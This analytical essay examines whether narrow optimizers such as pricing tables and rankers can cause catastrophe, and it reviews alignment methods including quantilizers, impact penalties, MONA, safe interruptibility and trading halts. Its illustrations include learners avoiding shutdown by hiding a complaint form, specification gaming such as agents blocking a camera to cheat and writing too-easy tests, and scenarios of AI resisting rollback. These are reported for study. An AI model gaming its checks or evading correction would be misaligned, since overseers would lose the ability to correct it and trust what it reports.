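Byrnes challenged his critics to describe a global catastrophe caused by an AI that doesn't search a world model for ways to reach its goal. One commenter replied with a program whose only objective is to have as many zeros as possible in memory. It can read and write memory but has no information about anything else.

In the commenter's scenario, the program first sets all the memory it can reach to zero. By trial and error, it finds a security flaw that lets it write to memory outside its own area. It then happens to find the network connection and requests that return replies full of zeros, and it sends so many of these requests that the traffic overloads other computers. A few steps later it blocks all radio communication, and finally it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The commenter admitted that this takes a lot of luck,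 but pointed out that evolution is also a simple process and has produced very complex results.

The early steps are believable. Someone in the same discussion recalled a program that won a competition by taking so much of a shared computer's memory that its rivals had too little left. The later steps are much harder to believe, because nothing seems to reward them. Once memory is full of zeros, more zeros can't raise the score, and nothing in the story explains why stronger radio signals would bring in more zeros.

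There is also only one copy of the program, so a single crash could end the run, whereas a population of bacteria can lose almost all its members and recover from the survivors. Writing zeros over other software's memory can easily crash a computer, and the commenter conceded that the program would need "some luck" to avoid destroying itself. If each of ten such accidents had an even chance of ending the run, the program would survive all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

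### The cost of blind search

Suppose a disaster takes ten exact steps, with 100 options at each. If the program gets no reward until it has completed all ten, a blind search may have to try all 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences, and "astronomically unlikely" is the right description. But if every correct step brings a reward, the program can settle each step before starting the next, so it needs at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 tries.

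Between these extremes, the cost depends mostly on how many steps the search has to get right between one reward and the next:

| Steps per reward | Most tries needed | Time at a million tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

The best defense of the view that narrow optimizers can't cause a catastrophe is that blind search is slow and easy to notice when it has to experiment on the outside world. A planner can reject bad options without trying them, while a blind search has to test each one, at a rate far below a million tries a second. A company that ran one two-week test at a time would need almost four years to try 100 options for a single step. Its failures would also be visible, giving people many chances to notice that something was wrong.

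Evolution avoids this problem partly because partial progress is often useful, as it was for the bacteria that adapted to one dose of antibiotic at a time. It also makes far more tries. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria, so 10²⁰ tries is a tiny fraction of a single round of cell division. Computers can make that many tries too, when each one takes very little computation. Bitcoin miners search for numbers by pure guessing, with no reward for a near miss, and in 2025 they together made about 10²¹ guesses a second. But the miners' computers check those guesses internally, without trying anything in the outside world.

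The calculation assumes there is only one route to disaster. If a million sequences would lead there, the search needs about 10¹⁴ tries, or three years at a million tries a second. The calculation also counts only the steps that the system has to discover for itself, and owners often supply the rest. The selling program of 2010 didn't have to discover how to reach the futures market, because people had connected it.

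### Harm that is too fast or too well hidden to stop

The total damage from a harmful process is roughly its rate of damage multiplied by how long it runs. That duration is the time people take to notice the process plus the time they take to stop it, and resisting correction lengthens only the time they take to stop it. A process can therefore do a great deal of harm without resisting anyone, if it does damage very quickly or if nobody notices it.

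Damage that happens too fast for people to stop can still be temporary. The flash crash was over before most people could react, but most prices recovered within the hour. Fast damage lasts only if it is hard to undo, like a bankruptcy or a death. An optimizer that controlled weapons, or a power grid in winter, could do irreversible damage in minutes.

Hidden harm is better documented. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an algorithm that American health care providers used to pick patients for extra help. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how sick the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick White patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, estimated that correcting it would raise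 the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm worked as its buyers expected, and the error became visible only when researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

A catastrophe is harder to hide than a smaller harm. Hadshar points out that a bad objective would have to seem good enough for people to use it where the stakes are high, and then turn out to be extremely wrong. An extremely wrong objective is less likely to seem good enough, but it is possible. She cites experiments in which the gap between the objective and what people wanted sometimes opened suddenly as the trained agents became more capable, so a system could pass its tests and go badly wrong after an upgrade.

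Harm can also go unnoticed because it is spread thinly across many people. If a ranker made each of two billion users sleep one minute less a night, they would lose about 3,800 years of sleep in total every night, and hardly any of them would notice. This is certainly harm on a great scale, though whether it counts as a catastrophe is debatable.

### Surviving correction without predicting it

Selection can survive attempts to correct it without anticipating them. Bacteria have no foresight, yet antibiotic resistance has continued through decades of deliberate countermeasures and kills more than a million people a year.

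The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a scammer's program posts 10,000 advertisements, and a platform's filter removes 99% of them. The program then makes 100 slightly altered copies of each of the 100 that remain. If those 100 got through because of a feature the copies inherit, such as an odd spelling, most of the next 10,000 will get through too. The program needs no information about the filter to do this. If the 100 got through by luck, their copies will do no better than the first batch.

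Selection doesn't require copying. In the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a commenter imagined many separate prediction projects, some of which happen to be biased in ways that make them less likely to be shut down. Suppose there are 100 projects, and half tend to make forecasts that please their funders. Each year, funders close 10% of the pleasing projects and 30% of the others. After five years, about 30 of the pleasing projects and 8 of the others remain. The pleasing projects' share has risen from half to nearly four-fifths, though nobody intended this and no project made a forecast about its own survival.

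People can also resist correction of a system, as when Facebook weakened its demotion of harmful posts to protect engagement. The company's managers needed to foresee only a loss of traffic. A defender of the foresight argument could reply that these managers have excellent world models, so foresight was present. But if their foresight counts, a narrow optimizer's lack of a world model no longer makes it safe, because its owners can supply the foresight.

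People may also keep a harmful system running because stopping it would set them back too far. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines countries that try to slow down a harmful automated economy and quickly fall behind their rivals. A system that people depend on in this way can stay switched on without planning for it.

### What Christiano meant by trial and error

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that post to replace the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise. In the first of its two scenarios, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. For example, trial and error can find ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because votes are easy to count, but it can't show whether electing that candidate would help create the kind of society the voter wants. Police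 forces similarly get better at reducing reported crime, which they can do by suppressing complaints.

For a while, people notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to understand, and "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" work against any large reform. People really are getting richer, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong, and the problem may never become obvious to everyone.

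In a post about the risks of narrow, non-agentic AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo read this scenario as a catastrophe caused by narrow optimizers, but he wasn't convinced. He asked how anyone could train a narrow system on whether a certain kind of extortion would get it arrested months later, or how a police algorithm could stop surveys from revealing its failures. He argued that an AI would need reasoning about as powerful and general as a person's to push a simple measure to extremes against "creative human opposition". If so, the worry is the familiar one about misaligned AI that makes plans.

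Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, or agents from non-agents. The systems in his scenario understand what they are doing. Developers are the ones using trial and error, because they don't understand how their systems work and have to choose them by results. Ngo added a note to his post saying that he no longer fully endorsed that part of it.

*What failure looks like* therefore does not argue that narrow optimizers can cause a catastrophe, though it is easy to read it that way. Christiano was fairly relaxed about existing ranking systems. He said that Facebook's feed steers the world toward political polarization in roughly the way a toaster steers it toward more toast, and that a better feed wouldn't necessarily be better at polarizing people. He considered A/B testing closer to real steering, because a company that tested more users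 for longer would push the world toward whatever it was selecting for. But he agreed with Ngo that such a process could shape the very long-term future only if its results carried over to situations it hadn't been tested on.

The toaster comparison is fair when considering what a ranker steers toward. It is little help in judging how much damage a side effect can do, because a side effect can grow with the number of users even if nothing selects for it.

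Ngo's other objections don't depend on his reading of Christiano. Governments can punish even the largest companies, and they already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller harms. The biggest technology companies have so much cash that competition doesn't force them to take terrible risks. The effects of millions of optimizers with different simple goals might also mostly cancel out. And if the harm were unprecedented, he expected unprecedented support for stopping it.

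These are good reasons to expect correction when harm is obvious, but they apply much less to harm that people can't see or can't agree about. Optimizers also offset one another only if their errors differ. Hedge funds may have lost so much at the same time in August 2007 because their errors were similar.

Ngo made a partial exception for emotional manipulation. Systems can collect a lot of data on it, they can work on one person at a time, and human psychology changes too slowly for the data to go out of date. Blind search also works best under these conditions, because each attempt takes few resources and feedback arrives quickly. He expected addictive AI to become a large public health problem, though not a catastrophic one.

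### How much a system must know to avoid correction

Ngo's point about creative opposition is the best argument that anticipating people takes a general world model. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must learn a world model to do well at a wide range of long tasks, which gives the argument some support. An agent that could defeat many different attempts to stop it, each lasting many steps, would need accurate information about what those attempts involved.

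The theorem doesn't apply to a system that only has to avoid one familiar kind of correction. For example, a Q-learner might run a customer service page and lose a day's reward whenever complaints go above 100, because the staff then switch it off. It can move the complaint form to a page that few people visit. After enough shutdowns, that action will have a high value in its table. The system will have learned to avoid correction as the Q-learning sellers learned to avoid a price war, using a few numbers and no representation of the staff.

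This works only for corrections that have already happened many times, so the table has no entry for the first court order or the first inspection. A system could also have a task model that includes a single safeguard, such as an exchange's rule for halting trades, and plan around it without modeling anything else about people. So how much a system must know depends on how varied and unfamiliar the opposition is, and it needs a general world model only if people keep coming up with new ways to stop it.

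### Danger from very good answers

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, published in 2022 under the pseudonym Veedrac, argues that the danger comes from optimization itself, whether or not a system has goals or makes long plans. In its main story, a company has built a very capable language model with no goals and no memory from one use to the next. A user asks for a good way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for programs to carry them out, and run those programs.

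The user doesn't run the code. Veedrac suggests that if he did, some of the programs might start improving the loop until it became a powerful agent that pursued paperclips regardless of the harm. This could happen without the model aiming for it, because the model gave a very effective answer, and building an agent is a very effective way to get paperclips.

If the story is plausible, a system can start a catastrophe without foreseeing it. But the model in the story has a lot of information about the world, including software, online shops and other AI systems, so it isn't a narrow optimizer. In the comments on the post, Veedrac agreed that optimization is safe when the possible answers are restricted enough, as in a numerical method for solving equations. A narrow optimizer's options are usually restricted too, to prices or posts, but both affect people.

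One critic objected that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan, so agency and the power to optimize can't be cleanly separated. Veedrac does rely on agents to explain the worst outcomes, writing that very few other things could destroy humanity so reliably. On that point, Veedrac agrees with the foresight argument.

A narrow process could still lead to such an outcome by producing something that isn't narrow, as natural selection did with humans. The second scenario in *What failure looks like* describes how training could produce systems with foresight without needing any itself. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. Once some of the policies understand the world and seek influence, they will score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Testing for systems that seem harmless then favors whatever is best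 at seeming harmless.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people might be unable to reverse such a change because they would have handed most of the world's work to a collective system much more powerful than themselves. That system could stop them from rolling it back and would have an incentive to do so.

### The record so far

Hadshar reviewed the evidence on *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without doing what its designers intended. She found strong evidence that it happens and cited a database of more than 70 examples. Most come from toy settings. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI player drove in circles to hit the same targets, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. No case up to 2023 had been catastrophic.

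The later failures in trading and social media don't overturn that finding. The crypto crash of October 2025 was expensive for those affected but didn't spread into a wider financial crisis. The earlier case of Myanmar is a more serious challenge to the finding. If Amnesty International is right about Facebook's ranking, an engagement proxy had already contributed to what most people would call a catastrophe, though how much it contributed is unknown.

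A record without catastrophes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Until recently, few AI systems had enough access to money, infrastructure or weapons to cause a catastrophe, and that access is growing.

### Which premises survive

Only the third premise holds, and only for opposition that keeps changing. The first fails because people may notice harm too late or never agree that it is happening. The second fails because selection can adapt after the fact, and because owners and customers may protect a system that cannot protect itself.

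The conclusion is false if a million deaths a year is a catastrophe. It is more plausible if catastrophe means extinction. People in many places would keep trying new ways to stop a process that threatened everyone, and they would almost certainly defeat a single program working by trial and error. A large population that copies itself and can survive losing most of its members would have a better chance, so a new disease is a more credible threat than the program that fills memory with zeros.

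## Which alignment methods still work

Much of today's alignment research is about language models, which can read instructions and explain their answers. A pricing table can't do either, so methods that depend on these abilities don't work on it. Methods that change what a system is scored on, or how far it may search, require much less of the system.

### Methods that need a reasoner

One way to align a language model is to give it written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes these as a partial substitute for constant human judgment, because an AI model can use them to generate feedback. A Q-learning table can't use a written principle such as "do not exploit tenants", so someone has to do the hard part of translating it into a reward or a ban.

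Honesty training rewards a model for saying what it believes, so it doesn't apply to a pricing program, which makes no statements. A video ranker does make predictions, and engineers can check that videos with a predicted 5% chance of a click get clicked 5% of the time. But a ranker can pass this check and still fill a feed with angry videos.

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and the competition should bring out information the judge would have missed. Two pricing tables can't argue, and they don't contain the information a judge would most need, such as how high prices affect customers.

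Developers can also read a model's stated reasoning. In the simulated investment fund, this showed why the language models disagreed, but the researchers had to change the game and rerun it to find the Q-learners' bias.

All four methods can still help if a second system does the reasoning. For example, a language model could score a ranker's posts against written principles. But its score is another proxy, which the ranker or the people who post can exploit.

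Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly works for these systems. Large neural networks are hard to interpret, but anyone can print out a Q-learning table, and in the two-seller pricing experiments each table had only 3,375 entries. A seller's own table doesn't show why a price cut earns little, because that depends on the rival's response, which is set by the rival's table. An auditor with both tables could trace what happens from every pair of prices, but real competitors don't share their software, and the tables change as the algorithms learn. Each extra seller also multiplies the entries in each table by 15, so with four sellers each table would have 759,375.

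### Learning the objective from people

If a system can't work out what people want, people can put more of it into the objective. A common method is to show someone two options, ask which is better, and fit a score r that predicts the answers:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A platform could ask users which of two posts they were glad to have seen, fit a score for each post to the answers, and rank by this score instead of by clicks. Equal scores predict an even split between two posts, and a one-point lead predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring post. The ranker would not need any information about why people answered as they did.

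Ranking by stated preference reduced anger in the Twitter study, but users can't report effects they haven't noticed. Someone who enjoyed a post may not know that a thousand similar ones have been making them sleep less.

A learned objective is therefore still a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal during ordinary behavior, which covers both learned scores and handwritten formulas. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed normally meant shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained a few self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the link between speed and journey time had never been tested under those conditions. One response is to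 keep the system close to ordinary behavior.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which ranks a set of ordinary actions by score and picks at random from the top few percent. The actions could be, for example, the ways human traders sell large blocks of shares. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her guarantee that the expected harm from picking from the top 1% is at most 100 times that of ordinary behavior.

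The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behavior. Picking from the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary sales causes a crash that costs $1 billion, so the expected harm is $10,000 per sale. With a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, the chance of a crash is at most one in 1,000, so the expected harm is at most $1 million. A maximizer has no such limit, because it will always choose the plan that causes the crash if that plan has the highest score.

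This works well for narrow optimizers because it needs only a score and a supply of ordinary actions. A simple version draws 100 ordinary actions and keeps the one with the highest score, and it has the same 100-fold limit.

The limit is much weaker when a system makes many choices. Suppose a disaster takes three particular actions in a row, each with a one in 1,000 chance in ordinary behavior, so the chance of all three is one in a billion. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at every step could raise that to one in 1,000, a million times higher. Repeated selection has the same problem. If a company tests 16 random variants of its latest ranker, keeps the best and starts again, the limit grows 16-fold each round and passes a million after five. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a serious drawback for software that acts thousands of times a day.

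The guarantee also assumes that ordinary behavior is fairly safe. A LessWrong discussion, *when to use quantilization*, considers hiring a teacher at random from those above a performance threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake. If all the teachers already game the measure as far as they can, choosing at random among them gives no protection. Some actions are also safe only while they are rare, as with portfolio insurance in the 1980s.

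*Embedded Agency* adds that someone has to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, possibly until the system suddenly fails. The paper also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize, but this hardly matters for a pricing rule, which builds no successors.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In all three, the quantilizers did better at the true goal than learners that maximized the score. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, so a learner that maximized the score leaned over and fell.

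Quantilizers did less well when compared with a program that imitated all the demonstrations. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations was much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so for these tasks the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would help.

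### Penalties for unusual behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues let the learner choose freely but subtract a penalty for unusual behavior. The learner maximizes

proxy reward − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how far the situations it reaches, and what it does in them, differ from ordinary behavior. They compared this with penalizing only differences in the choice of action, as developers commonly do when they train language models on human feedback. Besides traffic, they simulated a pandemic, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and insulin treatment, where it gave too much weight to saving money on insulin. The table shows performance on the true goal, where numbers closer to zero are better:

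| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The insulin results show why situations matter. Repeatedly giving a patient slightly less insulin than usual can eventually push their blood sugar far outside the healthy range, even though each change looks small.

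These figures are somewhat flattering, because they use the penalty strength that did best on the true goal, which a real designer couldn't measure. Laidlaw and colleagues do prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of r in ordinary behavior, and both gains are measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

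Suppose r is 0.9 and proxy scores follow a normal distribution. A system that spends all its time in the better-scoring half of ordinary situations has a χ² of 1 and an average proxy gain of 0.80, which guarantees a true gain of about 0.40. If it spends all its time in the top 1%, χ² rises to 99. The average proxy gain would then have to exceed 4.3 to guarantee any true gain, but it is only 2.7, so even a proxy this good doesn't guarantee improvement under such strong optimization.

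The kind of penalty also matters. Language model developers often penalize KL divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² divergence as behavior becomes more unusual. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, because some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models tested in the paper did not seem to have such errors. Trading programs may be at greater risk, because extreme price moves are far more common than a normal distribution predicts.

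### Penalizing side effects

An impact penalty discourages a system from changing things it has no reason to change. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives the general form

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R measures the impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. The task reward needs an upper limit, or a large enough gain could justify any amount of impact.

It is hard to choose what to compare the world with when penalizing a system for changing it. If the penalty measures differences from the starting state, the system may block changes it didn't cause. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes an example from a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The penalty made agents destroy cells that had appeared naturally, because removing them brought the world closer to its starting state.

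Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. But *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that this can lead to "offsetting". For example, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

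*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures impact by how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve other goals. For N other goals, the reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the value the system could still get if it pursued goal i. Suppose a warehouse robot has one such goal, worth 8 if the robot does nothing. A shortcut earns 5 but knocks over shelves, which lowers the other goal's value to 3. The long way earns 4 and lowers it only to 7.

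| λ | Shortcut | Long way | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Long way |
| 5 | −20 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

The other goals don't have to represent anything people value. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single goal that a neural network had generated from random exploration. In four SafeLife tasks, AUP reduced side effects to between 28% and about 75% of those of an agent with no penalty. It earned more reward than that agent in two tasks, about the same in one and less in another. With too large a penalty, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also can't prevent serious mistakes during training, before the agent has learned to avoid them.

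Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't require a system that can reason. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) shows that Q-learning still converges when it uses the AUP penalty. But the penalty can register only changes in what the system observes. A pricing program that observes only prices and sales won't be penalized for making tenants homeless. The penalty also requires a safe way for the system to do nothing. It isn't obvious what that would be for a ranker, since an empty feed is useless and a chronological one still influences people.

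Overman and Bayati address the choice of λ by adjusting it as the system runs:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and α is the rate of bad outcomes that people will accept. If α is 5%, one bad outcome raises λ as much as 19 good ones lower it. The long-run rate of bad outcomes then stays at or below α, as long as a high enough λ makes the system fall back on a safe action. In tests, which included limiting a deliberately misaligned coding agent, the actual rates closely matched the targets. The penalty can use any scoring program as an overseer, including a small language model, so it could be added to a narrow optimizer. But the method has to observe bad outcomes to correct for them, so it can't protect against a disaster that happens only once.

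### Limiting what a system may optimize through

Sometimes it is acceptable for a system to affect something but not to use it as a means to an end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political views are an example. Their method scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part.

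In the paper's illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, and the short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the short path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still take the short path.

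A recommender's designers could score each recommendation as if users' preferences had stayed as they were. The ranker doesn't need a world model for this, but its designers need to know which things are delicate and how they would change without the ranker. Over more than one step, ordinary experiments can't fully measure the effect that designers want to remove, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

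When tested on the simulated news site where an outer selection loop had favored recommenders that changed their users, the method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. A penalty on preference shifts is meant to prevent such changes, whereas a path-specific objective only removes the reward for causing them.

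That difference could be dangerous in a market. Treating the price as delicate would remove the reward for creating a bubble like the one the planning traders created. But a program scored as if its orders didn't move the price would also have less reason to sell slowly, which might make another flash crash more likely.

### Myopic learning with approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead a system optimizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards raise the value of the actions that led to them, so a system can learn a harmful multi-step strategy. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, so the learner doesn't need to look ahead itself.

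The MONA experiment closest to a narrow optimizer used an agent that relied on a table of values. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. When the agent optimized far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for double the reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also worked in two experiments with language models. In one, the models wrote tests for code they would write next. Ordinary training led them to write tests that were too easy, while MONA led to lower measured scores but better code.

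Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined released data from a neural-network version of the box game. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best version didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the game may not have learned to cheat either, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

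MONA is hard to apply to systems that learn from sales or clicks, because its approval must not depend on what actually happens. In the original experiments, cheating returned when approval was based on the results of letting another model finish the task. A company would therefore need a person or a model to judge prices in advance. MONA also can't prevent harm that takes only one step. Most rankers are already myopic, and showing someone an angry post because it will get clicks is a single step. MONA is more relevant to recommenders trained for long-term engagement and to traders that plan. Even there, a company could undo its protection by testing many versions and keeping those with the best long-term results.

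MONA's developers designed it for future systems whose strategies people can't understand. They don't recommend it for current systems, because it lowers performance somewhat and they think monitoring should come first.

### Interrupting a learner

Keeping a learner from learning to avoid interruption is easier when the learner is simple. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem using the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside.

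"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that interruptions don't bias Q-learning if they are forced actions. Q-learning updates its value estimate for an action using the best action available in the next situation, even if the system does something else. A forced stop therefore lowers the estimate for stopping but not the estimates for the actions that led there. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the system actually takes next, so interruptions also lower its estimates for earlier actions.

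Suppose a pricing program can earn 1 a day in a market where staff sometimes interrupt it, or 0.9 a day in one where they never do. Money tomorrow counts half as much as money today. Without interruptions, staying in the first market is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the second is worth 1.8. If the program is interrupted at least half the time in the first market, a Sarsa learner's estimate for that market falls below 1.75, and the learner moves to the second. A Q-learner's estimate remains 2, so it stays. Sarsa would behave the same way with a small change, which is to update during an interruption using an action it would have chosen itself.

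The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so staff can't interrupt it every time at first, but they can interrupt it more and more often as it learns. The effect of an interruption also depends on how the software records it. The customer service program that learned to hide its complaint form had lost a day's reward at each shutdown, and it recorded the loss in its table as a result of its own actions. If the software had recorded each shutdown as a forced action in the next situation, keeping the form visible would not have lost value.

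Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for good policies can be made safely interruptible. This looks hard for evolutionary search, because variants that people interrupt less often will tend to score higher and leave more copies.

The result also doesn't extend naturally to groups of learners. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learners may also learn from one another's interruptions. If staff stop one pricing program, a rival program may adapt to the unusual price that results. They found that separate learners can be made safe to interrupt if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected data. Competing firms would have little reason to tell each other when they interrupt their programs.

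### Price bands and trading halts

Engineering limits restrict what a system can do, or how long it can act before people step in, and they don't depend on what the system has learned.

The best-tested examples are in financial markets. In 2010, prices began to recover just after a five-second halt in E-mini trading. The timing is encouraging, though buyers might have returned anyway. The joint committee advising the two US regulators issued recommendations in February 2011, which CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists. US exchanges later introduced price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

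These bands would have prevented the penny trades of 2010, but they caused other problems on August 24, 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. With so many shares halted or not yet open, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth and were reluctant to buy them. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index was down only about 5%. Halts that made sense for individual shares had together made other prices less reliable. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

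The whole US stock market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% during most of the day. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|
| March 9 | −7.6% |
| March 12 | −9.5% |
| March 16 | −12.0% |
| March 18 | −5.2% |

Prices fell much further after two of the halts, but never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt on the same day. A halt is only meant to give people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy, so prices can still fall afterward if the news is bad. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. Its members had helped design and run the system, so its verdict wasn't independent, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without halts.

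An approaching halt may also speed up selling, because people rush to sell before they are locked in. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new system halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 4, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened even faster on January 7, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. The two limits were so close together that people had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

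Other evidence is mixed. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders sped up their trades before a US halt in October 1997. A study of Taiwan's daily price limits found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same near the lower one. The US working group saw no significant magnet effect in March 2020. Hui Chen and colleagues built a model in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it, so the effect is at least plausible in theory.

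The magnet effect depends on traders anticipating the halt. An approaching halt doesn't directly make a fixed rule like the 2010 selling program sell faster, but the program may speed up if people do, because their trades raise the volume that sets its pace. A system that learns from experience could also learn to sell faster before halts if they were frequent enough.

### Pre-trade checks and kill switches

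Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, brokers that give traders access to a market must check their orders before they reach it. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's order router malfunctioned in 2012. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. The case is evidence that requiring such checks is useless if a firm doesn't implement them properly, but it isn't evidence that the checks themselves don't work.

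A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 is a better test. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, briefly pushing down European prices, before the trader canceled the order. The controls prevented a much bigger accident, though a stricter limit would have blocked the whole order.

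Such checks would probably not have stopped the mutual fund company's sale in 2010. The order was intentional, the company owned enough shares to justify it, and each small piece looked normal. A useful check would have to respond to the order's effect on the market, for example by slowing sales when buyers disappear.

A kill switch stops a program or cancels all its outstanding orders. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that use trading algorithms to have one. A narrow optimizer won't plan to resist it, but people still have to notice the problem and know what to switch off. Knight Capital's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. An automatic switch that stopped trading once losses reached a limit would have been much faster.

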